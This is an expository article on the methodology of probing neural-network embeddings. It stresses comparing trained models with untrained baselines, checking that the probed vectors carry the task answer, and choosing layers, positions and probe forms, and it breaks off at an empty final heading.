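# Checking that probed embeddings reflect a model's training: comparisons before and after training

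## What a probe measures and what it leaves open

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal vectors hold. A researcher runs inputs through the network, records the vectors it produces, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from its vector alone, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb or the latitude of a named city. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry the property in a form the probe can pick up. Researchers usually want to conclude more than this, most often that the network learned the property during its own training, and they need further evidence to do so.

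A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting vector on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an embedding, or representation. A network that reads text first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called a token embedding. Every later layer then computes a new vector at each token's position, using information from other positions as well. For a sentence of twelve tokens, thirty layers therefore produce 360 embeddings, and a probing study has to choose among them. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of concepts in language models, covers every layer and represents the whole text with either the vector at the last token, which can use information from everything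 before it, or the average over all tokens.

The weights start as random numbers. Training changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on some body of data. The loss and data together make up the training objective. For a language model, the objective is to predict the next token of existing text, and for a translation network, it is to produce the French translation of an English sentence. Neither objective includes verb tense explicitly. People use probes to investigate questions such as whether the network learns to encode tense anyway.

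Most probes are linear. For a property with two values and an embedding h, a linear probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where w is a list of learned weights as long as h, b is a learned number, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability of, for instance, past tense. Geometrically, the probe is fitted to separate past-tense from present-tense sentences with a flat boundary. Mass-mean probing, the method used in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), is simpler because it sets w to the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the output, so its boundary can curve. With all of these probes, the researcher freezes the network and fits only the probe's parameters.

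The term "probe" goes back to work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on successive layers of image classification networks to predict each picture's class. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out pictures fell almost without interruption from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. Similar work on language had started a year earlier with classifiers trained on word vectors, as Belinkov recounts in the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, and by 2018 several groups were probing the embeddings of whole sentences. Probes are now also used in products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and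 colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's language model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. Such a probe adds little computation because the model already computes the embeddings. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one that scores every token while the model is still generating text.

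### One study from sentence to score

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) devised ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, including one for verb tense. They drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label the main verb of each as past or present. They used 100,000 sentences to train the probe, 10,000 to tune it and 10,000 for the final test. Half the sentences in each set are past and half present, so the chance level is 50%. A verb form that serves as the main verb in one set never does so in another, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

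One of the networks they probed is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. To get one embedding per sentence, the researchers took the largest value of each dimension across the word vectors. They trained this network to translate English into French on about two million sentences from the European Parliament. They then froze it, ran the book sentences through it, and fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear probe, to the training set embeddings. The probe predicted the correct tense for 87.8% of the test sentences.

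Belinkov uses the same figure, 87.8, to ask whether such a score is high or low. It looks high compared with the chance level of 50%, but less impressive compared with the 77.7% achieved by a classifier that sees only which words occur in the sentence. That classifier does well because sentences often contain several verbs in the same tense, so the other verbs indicate the answer. Errors in the parser's labels also limit the score a probe can reach. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the labels were right for 85% of them. With so small a sample, that estimate could be off by five points either way, but 87.8% is evidently about as high as anyone could expect.

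### What the score depends on

Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f the network, D_O the network's training data, and D_P the data for training and testing the probe. Accuracy depends on all four, and Conneau and colleagues' results show how much it changes when one of them does. The same embeddings yield 89.5% with a small nonlinear probe instead of logistic regression. With logistic regression, a convolutional network trained on the same translation task scores 85.6%, and the original architecture trained to translate into German instead of French scores 89.1%.

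According to Belinkov, the effect of the probing data has been studied less, but work on Gemini shows that it can be large. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the network and the property were the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to use linear or nonlinear probes because they disagree about what the score should measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about a property such as tense. On that view, a weak probe gives a poor estimate, so one should always use the best probe available. The paper acknowledges an awkward consequence of this view. The network computes the embedding from the sentence, so the embedding cannot hold more information about tense than the sentence does.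 As long as different sentences get different embeddings, it does not hold less either, so every layer holds the same amount of information about tense as the raw text.

Alain and Bengio had already used a photograph of a lion to illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable. The image file printed as a page of computer code contains more information than a small version of the picture, but only the picture is useful to someone standing in front of the lion. From layer to layer, a network changes how easily a property can be read, and a limited probe is sensitive to that change. A powerful probe may instead work out the property itself from whatever information the embedding retains. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, are one way to detect this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability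 research, recommends using the least expressive probe that will do the job unless there is a reason to use a more expressive one. That seems right when the question is about the network, but even a linear probe has limitations, as its scores on untrained networks show.

### Three claims that rest on one number

Suppose a linear probe predicts tense from a trained network's embeddings with 84% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Researchers have used scores like this to support three different claims: that tense can be read from the embeddings, that training put this information there, and that the network uses it. The third claim is the strongest. It means that the network's outputs would change if the information about tense were removed.

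Belinkov's survey collects examples of how easily writers move from one of these claims to another. Conneau and colleagues describe a successful probe as evidence that the network is "storing readable tense information", which sounds like the modest claim but leaves unclear whether the information is there because of training. Other authors in the survey take a linear probe to reveal features that the network uses. Philosophers have distinguished some of these claims more carefully. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's proposal, which has separate criteria for whether a pattern of activations bears information about something and whether the system uses that information in its task. Neither criterion concerns where the information came from, so the claim about training needs a separate argument.

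The 84% accuracy shows that this probe can read tense from the embeddings of sentences like these. If the test set has 10,000 sentences, the standard error is about 0.4 of a percentage point, so luck cannot explain a lead of 34 points over chance.

To test the claim about training, the researcher could repeat the procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If the new probe scores 83%, training accounts for at most one percentage point of the original 84%, and nearly all of the readable tense information was there before training. If the new probe scores 55%, training has added 29 points. The researcher can't tell which is the case from the original 84% alone.

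The probe's score of 84% also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. To test this, the researcher could remove from the embedding the direction that the probe relies on, run the rest of the network, and check whether the translations get worse. Belinkov cites removal experiments on a language model in which properties that were easy for a probe to read did not always matter much to the model's predictions.

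An untrained encoder can score as well on a probe as a trained one. When Conneau and colleagues left their bidirectional LSTM untrained, the linear probe for tense scored 88.7%, slightly more than the 87.8% it reached after training on translation. With the nonlinear probe, the trained model scored slightly higher, at 89.5% against 89.2%. Only the layers above the lookup table were random. The token embeddings had already been trained on a large body of text, so the baseline was not a fully untrained model. These scores don't show that learning to translate into French made tense easier to read, though a score of 87.8% reported alone would have suggested it to most readers.

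Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, say the standard procedure in work on vision models is to train a linear probe and declare a factor represented if the probe's accuracy is high. They show that a random network can also pass this test if its embeddings have enough dimensions.

### Three checks and their order

To show that a model learned the information a probe recovers from its embeddings, a study needs to establish first that those embeddings could reflect learning, and then that they do. Three checks are used to establish this.

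The first step is the task-answer check, which uses a probe to predict the answer to the network's own training task from the layer and position under study, such as the next token for a language model or the picture's class for an image classifier. Alain and Bengio's original probes did this. A failure suggests that the network never learned its task, or that the answer is not yet available where the embeddings were taken. Either way, a researcher can learn little about what the network gained from its task by probing for tense there. Some studies test the network's behaviour instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 language models that all score above chance on tests of syntax, so they have some competence for a probe to find. Testing behaviour is a sensible precaution, but it does not show which layer to probe.

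The next check is whether inputs that differ in the structure under study get different embeddings. Minimal pairs such as "She walks home" and "She walked home" suit this check because they differ only in tense. If both sentences in a pair get the same vector, no probe can distinguish them. A high score on ordinary sentences must then come from something that tends to accompany the property, such as the tense of a sentence's other verbs, which often matches that of the main verb.

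The last check is the gain over the untrained network, which is the probe's score on the trained network minus the same probe's score on untrained ones. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studies a network that reads a whole number n digit by digit and writes out n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. A linear probe recovers the remainder of n after division by 16 with an accuracy of 1.000 from both the trained network and a random one. For the leading digit of the result, the accuracy is 0.995 from the trained network and 0.852 from the random one. Both scores on the trained network are close to perfect, but only the score for the leading digit reflects anything that training added.

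*DeepCodeProbe* (2024), a study of networks trained on program code, compares the trained network with randomly initialised versions by measuring how similar their embeddings of near-duplicate pieces of code are. It then trains the probe on both sets of embeddings.

The order of the checks matters mainly because a gain of zero is ambiguous without the other two. If trained and untrained networks show no difference, training may have had no effect on the property, but the embeddings may also come from the wrong layer, or the probing data may let the probe succeed without using the structure. Once the task answer has been confirmed and the minimal pairs separated, the last two explanations are much less likely, and a zero is more informative. The two earlier checks also need only the existing network, while measuring the gain requires building untrained copies and repeating the whole procedure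 on each, which is wasted work if the embeddings were the wrong ones.

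## Why a network that has learned nothing can pass a probe

An untrained network's embeddings still depend on its input. Its random weights stay fixed, so the same sentence always gets the same embedding, and a probe can learn from labelled examples which embeddings go with which label. How well the probe performs depends on how much of the input the random layers preserve, and in what form.

### Distinct inputs stay distinct

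Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position takes in information only from earlier ones, through attention. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one over the random draw of the starting weights, these networks give any two different prompts up to the model's maximum length different vectors at the last token. This holds both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

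The proof has three steps. The first is to show that r is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. This is true because each operation in the network (multiplication, exponentials, division by something positive) is real-analytic, and so is any combination of them.

The second step considers the squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and we can construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the layers so that the last vector is a token embedding plus a position vector. If they differ earlier,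 we can set one part of the attention mechanism to copy the first differing token to the end. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that fail to separate at least one pair also has measure zero.

The last part of the argument covers training. A gradient step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is also analytic, and it is locally invertible outside another thin set, so it cannot flatten a region of possible weights that has volume onto a thin set. After each step, the weights therefore still follow a continuous distribution, and the probability of a collision is still zero.

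The theorem assumes analytic activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside each layer), starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, on all the data or in batches. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic activations. The proof does not cover the older ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, or quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few permitted values. One can also deliberately cause a collision by giving two tokens exactly the same token embedding, so that prompts that differ only in those tokens get the same vector.

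The theorem as stated covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the steps. The search for collisions in real models is therefore useful evidence in its own right. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two within their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt from a layer's vectors at all positions. It works one position at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the vector there. It recovered all 100 prompts they tested on GPT-2 Small exactly.

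### Training cannot add information

If the network maps distinct sentences to distinct embeddings, those embeddings hold as much information about a property as the raw text does, whether or not the network has been trained. The proof in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses the mutual information between a property T and an embedding R, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. By the data-processing inequality, I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for any function c, so no calculation on R can increase the mutual information.

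If S is the sentence and f is the network, this gives I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). When no two sentences share an embedding, one can in principle compute S from f(S), so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; f(S)) as well, and the two quantities are equal.

The tense task has two equally common labels, so H(T) is one bit. The parser assigned the labels from the sentence alone, so I(T; S) is also one bit. The embeddings of trained and untrained networks therefore hold the same one bit about tense. This follows if different sentences have different embeddings, which the paper assumed because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. The theorem now proves it for decoder-only transformers.

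Training can still change how easily a probe reads the property. The paper calls this ease of extraction and describes it as hard to define, though description-length probes are one attempt to measure it. Its own experiments show that ease of extraction affects every real probe. They compare embeddings from multilingual BERT, a language model that takes in the whole sentence at once, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. The task is to name each word's part of speech. A BERT embedding identifies the word as well as its context, so it cannot hold less information than the fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages the probe did slightly worse with BERT, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes had too few labelled words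 to learn the right function, so even a study designed to measure information partly measures ease of extraction.

### What a random layer passes on

One might expect untrained networks to be bad at this, with the information all there but hopelessly scrambled. A simplified recurrent network shows why they often aren't. Let x_i be the token embedding of the i-th word and h_i the vector the network computes at that word, and leave out the nonlinear function:

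h_i = W x_i + U h_{i−1}

Here W and U are tables of random weights. Substituting the same formula for h_{i−1}, and so on back, gives

h_i = W x_i + U W x_{i−1} + U² W x_{i−2} + …

The current word enters through W, the previous one through UW and the one before that through U²W. Because these tables differ, a word leaves a different trace depending on how far back it occurred. A linear probe can learn to identify the previous word from the UW part. Conneau and colleagues describe the effect of the random recurrent table as a form of positional encoding.

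Random weights needn't make individual words harder to read with a linear probe either. Suppose a random matrix W turns a token embedding x of 300 numbers into a vector Wx of 4,096. The 300 columns of W are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any linear probe w on the token embeddings there is a linear probe w′ on the wider vectors with w′ · Wx = w · x for every x.

Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing. They feed a signal into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a linear readout on top, for tasks such as speech recognition and time-series prediction. Probing an untrained network uses the same set-up for a different purpose. Designers of one kind of reservoir, the echo state network, usually keep U small enough that the effect of old inputs gradually fades.

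The nonlinear function that the formula leaves out can make a label easier to predict with a linear probe. Suppose two features a and b are each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line in the plane of a and b separates the two labels. But if we add a third number, c = max(0, a + b − 1), the linear formula a + b − 2c equals the label in all four cases. A random layer won't contain exactly this c, but if it has thousands of random nonlinear features, some weighted combination of them will often work. Thomas Cover made the general point in 1965 that a complex classification problem is more likely to have a linear solution once a nonlinear map has spread the data out in a high-dimensional space.

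A probe can guess many labels from the words alone. In 95.2% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. A nonlinear probe on the average of the token embeddings, which contains no information about word order, reaches 89.1% accuracy. When the label is whether the subject is singular or plural, it matches the majority in the sentence 75.9% of the time, and the same kind of probe reaches 82.1%. Token embeddings trained on large amounts of text already reflect tense and number, so a random encoder on top of them starts with a good deal of linguistic information that it didn't learn.

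### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau and colleagues tested directly whether sentence embeddings preserve individual words. They chose 1,000 mid-frequency words, collected sentences containing exactly one of them, and used a nonlinear probe to identify that word from the sentence's embedding. The bidirectional LSTM scored 88.8% untrained, and every trained version scored lower. It scored 87.3% after training on inference between sentences, between 56% and 58.3% after training on translation (depending on the target language), and 17.5% after training to reproduce the input sentence.

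That last figure is odd, because a network that learns to reproduce its input must have kept the words. Training had made them harder for the probe to read, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that this is because the network stores them in a complicated way. Their explanation fits the argument about information and ease of extraction.

An untrained network's score depends heavily on how the network combines its word vectors. When the same untrained LSTM represented the sentence by its final vector instead of the maximum over all its word vectors, the probe's accuracy on word content fell from 88.8% to 43.8%, probably because information about early words had weakened by the end of the sentence. An untrained convolutional network scored only 17.1% on word content, and its score for tense was 78.2%, against 87.9% after training on translation into French. So an untrained network doesn't always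 score well, and a high score from one architecture is little guide to how another will do. Training also helped the LSTM on other properties. The probe's accuracy at identifying a sentence's top-level grammatical pattern rose from 71.8% to 81.9% after training on translation into French.

One of the untrained LSTM's results has no obvious explanation. The network scored 73.3% at detecting sentences in which the researchers had swapped a noun or verb for an unsuitable one, though word identity and position shouldn't be enough for this task. The average of token embeddings scored 54.2%, and training the LSTM on translation did not improve its score. But Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, report 49.7% for a random LSTM on the same task, which is chance level, so the 73.3% may partly depend on details of the set-up.

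Wieting and Kiela measured how much sentence encoders gain from training. They built three random encoders on top of trained word vectors. One multiplied each word's vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, one was a random LSTM, and one was an echo state network. They trained only a logistic regression on the 4,096-dimensional embeddings, for ten practical tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of hand-labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors and might have done better with the newer ones.

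The untrained encoders did well partly because of their width, meaning the number of dimensions in their embeddings. Averaging the original 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy at classifying questions by type. Using a random matrix to project the vectors to 4,096 dimensions before averaging raised this to 88.8%, and an echo state network with 24,576 dimensions reached 92.2%. Comparing a wide trained encoder with a narrow average of word vectors can therefore make an effect of width look like an effect of training.

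Training helped more where word order mattered. Wieting and Kiela ran their encoders on Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, one of which is to detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped. The random table with pooling, which ignores word order, scored 49.8%. The echo state network, which retains some of the order, scored 62.9%, and the trained SkipThought encoder scored 69.4%. Their scores for tense were much closer, at 86.3%, 86.6% and 90.2%.

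### How the probe's own training data changes the result

In these experiments the word vectors at the bottom had already been trained. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used an untrained baseline whose token embeddings were also random. They compared it with LSTMs trained on news text with several objectives, including English-to-German translation and language modelling. Their probe, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, took the vector at a single word and predicted either the word's part of speech, out of 45, or its supertag, out of 1,327. A supertag describes how a word combines with others in the sentence, so it depends more on context.

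They then repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the first LSTM layer for the bidirectional language model and the better of two translation models, both trained on five million sentences. The third column gives the accuracy from assigning each word its most frequent tag.

| Property | Probe data used | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Translation | Language model |
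|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

With all the probe data, the language model beats the untrained network by 2.5 points on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the same language model beats the same untrained network by 19.5 points, and the untrained network does worse than the table of most frequent tags. A second untrained network with different random weights scored within about a point of the first, so the choice of random weights doesn't explain the difference.

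Zhang and Bowman thought that the probe was memorising. The probe can recover neighbouring words from an untrained network's vectors, and about 40,000 labelled sentences repeat many word combinations often enough for it to learn their tags, while a few hundred do not. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of places away from the one whose vector they were given. The probes did better with the untrained LSTMs than with any of the trained ones. Nearby words are harder to recover from the trained networks, yet these networks still support better tagging, so their advantage must come from something else.

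Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that one can conclude that the something else is grammar. In the same kind of test on BERT, with about 43,000 training examples, the probe identified the next word from a single embedding in up to 62.3% of cases and the previous word in up to 51.2%, compared with around 12% at the input layer, before any mixing between positions. This led them to propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that a study claiming to have found linguistic structure in embeddings should first be able to reject this hypothesis.

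Kunz and Kuhlmann think that comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't show why the trained one does better. It might have learned grammar, or it might encode the same neighbouring words in a form that is easier for the probe to use. Zhang and Bowman's result is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation, that trained networks just encode their neighbours more exactly. But a trained embedding could still encode the previous word's type clearly and its identity only vaguely, which would be almost as useful for tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann are also sceptical about reducing the probe's training data, because there is no theory for determining how few examples are too few to learn the task from scratch.

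The objection is a good one against claims about grammar. It is weaker against the narrower claim that training made the property easier for a probe to read, because a more convenient encoding of the context would also be a result of training.

### Random encoders and particle tracks

This also applies outside language. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, studied data from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record a charged particle's path as a cloud of points in space, each with an amount of charge. They used two kinds of encoder, both of which produced embeddings of 512 numbers. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network with 21 million weights, which combines nearby points. The other, modelled on PointNet, had only about 84,000 weights. It applies the same layers to each point separately,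 then takes the largest value of each dimension over all the points.

The researchers trained each encoder on a simple two-way classification, froze it, and fitted new probes for other tasks, including tasks from the other detector. They also fitted probes to encoders with random weights. One task was to distinguish three kinds of magnesium decay, where always guessing the most common kind is right 54.3% of the time. A linear probe on the random ResNet scored 91.1%, which training raised to 97.8%. On the random PointNet it scored 99.8%, so training could add almost nothing. For sorting oxygen events by number of tracks, training on the same experiment raised probe accuracy from 60.1% to 70.1% for the ResNet and from 80.1% to 83.5% for the PointNet.

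The PointNet's design probably explains its advantage before training. With a single random layer, each number in the embedding would record how far the cloud of points extends in one random direction in the combined space of position and charge. The physicists had labelled the magnesium events by how far the particle travelled and how much energy it had, and 512 such measurements carry a lot of information about both.

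Wheeler and colleagues report that in all 16 of their linear-probe comparisons, macro-F1 rose more from the naive guess to the random encoder than from the random encoder to the trained one. Macro-F1 averages a score over the classes, so it penalises a guess that always names the same class. By plain accuracy, training accounted for nearly all of the improvement in one case, where a ResNet was used to tell three-track from four-track boron events. The naive guess was right 51.7% of the time, the random ResNet 52.1%, and the ResNet trained on the oxygen data 62.7%. The random PointNet reached 87.2% on the same events.

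## Confirming that the probed embeddings carry the answer to the task

The encoders in the particle-track study produce one embedding per event, so there was little doubt about which vector to probe. A language model produces many more vectors, some of which may have little to do with its answer, so checking that the chosen vectors carry the answer comes before probing them for tense or other properties.

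The researcher first runs the network on the inputs meant for the probe and measures how often it is right. A model trained to translate parliamentary speeches may do badly on sentences from novels, and its embeddings of those sentences are then poor evidence of what it learned. Next, the researcher trains a probe to predict the answer from the chosen embeddings. The researcher compares the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs with the network's accuracy on the same inputs and with the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer. If the probe comes close to the network, the embeddings carry the answer, and it makes sense to probe them for other properties. If the probe does no better than guessing the most frequent answer, the researcher should try another layer, position or probe before testing for other properties.

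"The answer" can mean the correct answer or the one the network gives. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes for both. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and probed the vector at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result. In the last few layers, the probes predicted the first digit the model would write with about 92% accuracy, and the correct first digit with over 90%. A probe for the model's own digit can reach 100% even if the model is bad at sums. Researchers usually compare a probe for the correct digit with the model's accuracy, but here that was about 50% because the team had balanced the data between sums the model got right and wrong.

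At the final layer and last token, the check mostly tests the probe. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model produces the next token from this vector alone, by multiplying it by a table of output weights. That table is a linear classifier, so a linear probe could in principle reproduce the model's choice exactly. If the probe does much worse than the model, it probably had too little data or poor training settings.

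### What goes wrong without the check

A probe may find nothing because the researcher read the wrong vector. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer an agent through a grid. They cut off its written reasoning at many points and recorded which of four directions it chose when forced to answer there. A linear probe trained and tested at random positions in the reasoning predicted the direction with 65.5% accuracy, where chance is 25%. At positions where the model was most inclined to produce direction words, a probe reached 80.0%. For a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the accuracies were 34.7% and 50.3%. A researcher who sampled only random positions in the second model might have concluded that it barely encodes its next move.

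In *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), a failed check of this kind ended the experiment before the researchers intervened on an internal state with 16 possible values. The transformers answered every test problem correctly, but in the model chosen for development, no linear probe at any of 20 preset sites met the criteria for recovering that state. The best probe scored 23.8%. The researchers did not conclude that the information was absent.

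A high probe score can also mislead if the network doesn't use the information the probe found. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link. Depth may still matter earlier in the computation, since other interventions suggested that these directions help determine where attention goes. The task-answer check would not have exposed this problem, because the same embeddings also carry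 the answer.

### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers often start with a middle layer because they expect early layers to be still processing the input and late ones to be preparing the output. Training a probe at every layer is more reliable but needs labels and computing time. In GPT-OSS-20B, Dimofte and colleagues found almost the same accuracy from layer 11 to layer 20, with a best score of 81.8% at layer 17. Position mattered more, since their selected positions beat random ones by 12 to 16 points at every layer.

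The choice of layer matters more when the model needs several layers to compute the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from given premises. They measured their probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and had reached about 0.95 by layer 16. Picking the best layer on the test data would inflate the score, so they used only the training data to pick it. They did this in 30 separate rounds and picked layer 18 each time.

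An early layer can fail the check and still matter to the task. At layer 5 of Gemma, Sun and colleagues could read the digits of the two numbers being added, which the network needs to compute the sum, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. The first digit of the sum became readable only much later in the network. A researcher interested in such intermediate steps can run the task-answer check at a later layer and then use interventions to connect the two layers.

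In a decoder-only model, researchers usually probe the embedding of the last token because it can draw on the whole text and the model uses it to produce the next output. But that output may have nothing to do with the property being probed. For a fact about a named place, such as its latitude, researchers often probe the last token of the name instead.

### Averaging, attention and the form of the probe

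Averaging over tokens avoids having to choose a position, and it works well when many positions carry the signal. Suppose a property shifts the embedding by s at each position that carries it, and unrelated variation has standard deviation σ and is independent between positions. Averaging T positions reduces that standard deviation to σ/√T. If all of them carry the signal, the average shift is still s, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from s/σ to √T · s/σ. If only one does, the average shift falls to s/T and the ratio to s/(σ√T). With 100 tokens, averaging multiplies the ratio by ten in the first case and divides it by ten in the second.

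Real texts fall in between. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining token vectors on 17 concepts in three language models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best method had an average AUC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. Its lead was larger on moderately difficult concepts, between 0.04 and 0.11.

It also matters whether the tokens come from the prompt or from the model's output. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested whether captions of similar images get similar embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of 128 tokens that the model generated about a caption worked better than using any single one. Averaging over the prompt's tokens worked no better than using the best of its late tokens, probably because the embeddings of early tokens can't reflect later ones.

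For pairs of inputs that differ only in their last token, averaging adds nothing. All the earlier vectors are identical, so the difference between the two averages is

m − m′ = (h_T − h′_T) / T,

which is the last-token difference divided by the length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms this on 5,030 claims, each followed by either "Yes" or "No". The division is not harmless, because it shrinks the difference more for long claims. Without it, the share of claims that a mass-mean probe called true fell from 66% to 55%.

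An attention probe learns which positions to use. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a trained query vector q scores each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and a linear classifier reads the weighted average:

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s),  score = w · Σ_t a_t h_t + b

An attention probe suits a signal that appears at a few unpredictable places, but the extra freedom does not always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did consistently worse than linear probes on plain averages when the inputs were embeddings re-expressed as distances to a set of reference points. An attention probe also supports a less specific conclusion, that the answer is readable somewhere in the text so far.

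The probe's form can cause a false negative even at the right position. In the addition experiment, a linear regression that predicted the digit as a single number failed at every layer. Logistic regression, which has separate weights for each digit, did well, as did a probe that reads the digit as an angle. The digits lie roughly on a circle in the embedding space, so no single direction puts them in order. More flexible probes can cause false positives. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) attributes part of a nonlinear probe's success to the probe doing some of the addition itself. Sun and colleagues have some evidence that their own nonlinear probes did not do this, since at layer 5 the probes could read the two numbers but could not yet produce the sum.

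### A reasoning model's final answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early a reasoning model settles on its answer. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer four-option multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict its final answer letter, whether or not it was correct. They tested the probes on 528 held-out questions at every point in the written reasoning, then averaged accuracy over the points in each response and then over questions.

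At layer 32, the linear probe scored 31.85% and the attention probe scored 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24% at its best layer. A researcher with only the linear probe would have concluded that the middle of the network contains almost no information about the answer.

Boppana and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the model doesn't store its answer in every token's vector. That is plausible, but the linear probe received one vector at a time, while the attention probe received the vectors for all the text up to that point. A linear probe on the average of the same vectors would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra vectors and how much from learning how to weight them. The linear probe also used training settings chosen for the attention probe. Those settings matter a great deal here, since the attention probe scored only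 about 25.5% with a hundredth of the learning rate.

The random-label result can't show whether the probe works out answers for itself. If the labels are random for each question, no probe can predict them for new questions, however powerful it is. Control tasks that measure selectivity avoid this limitation by reusing the same random labels in training and testing. The 28% result does confirm the chance level, and the test would have revealed some kinds of leak between training and test data.

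### An answer that bypasses the latent tokens

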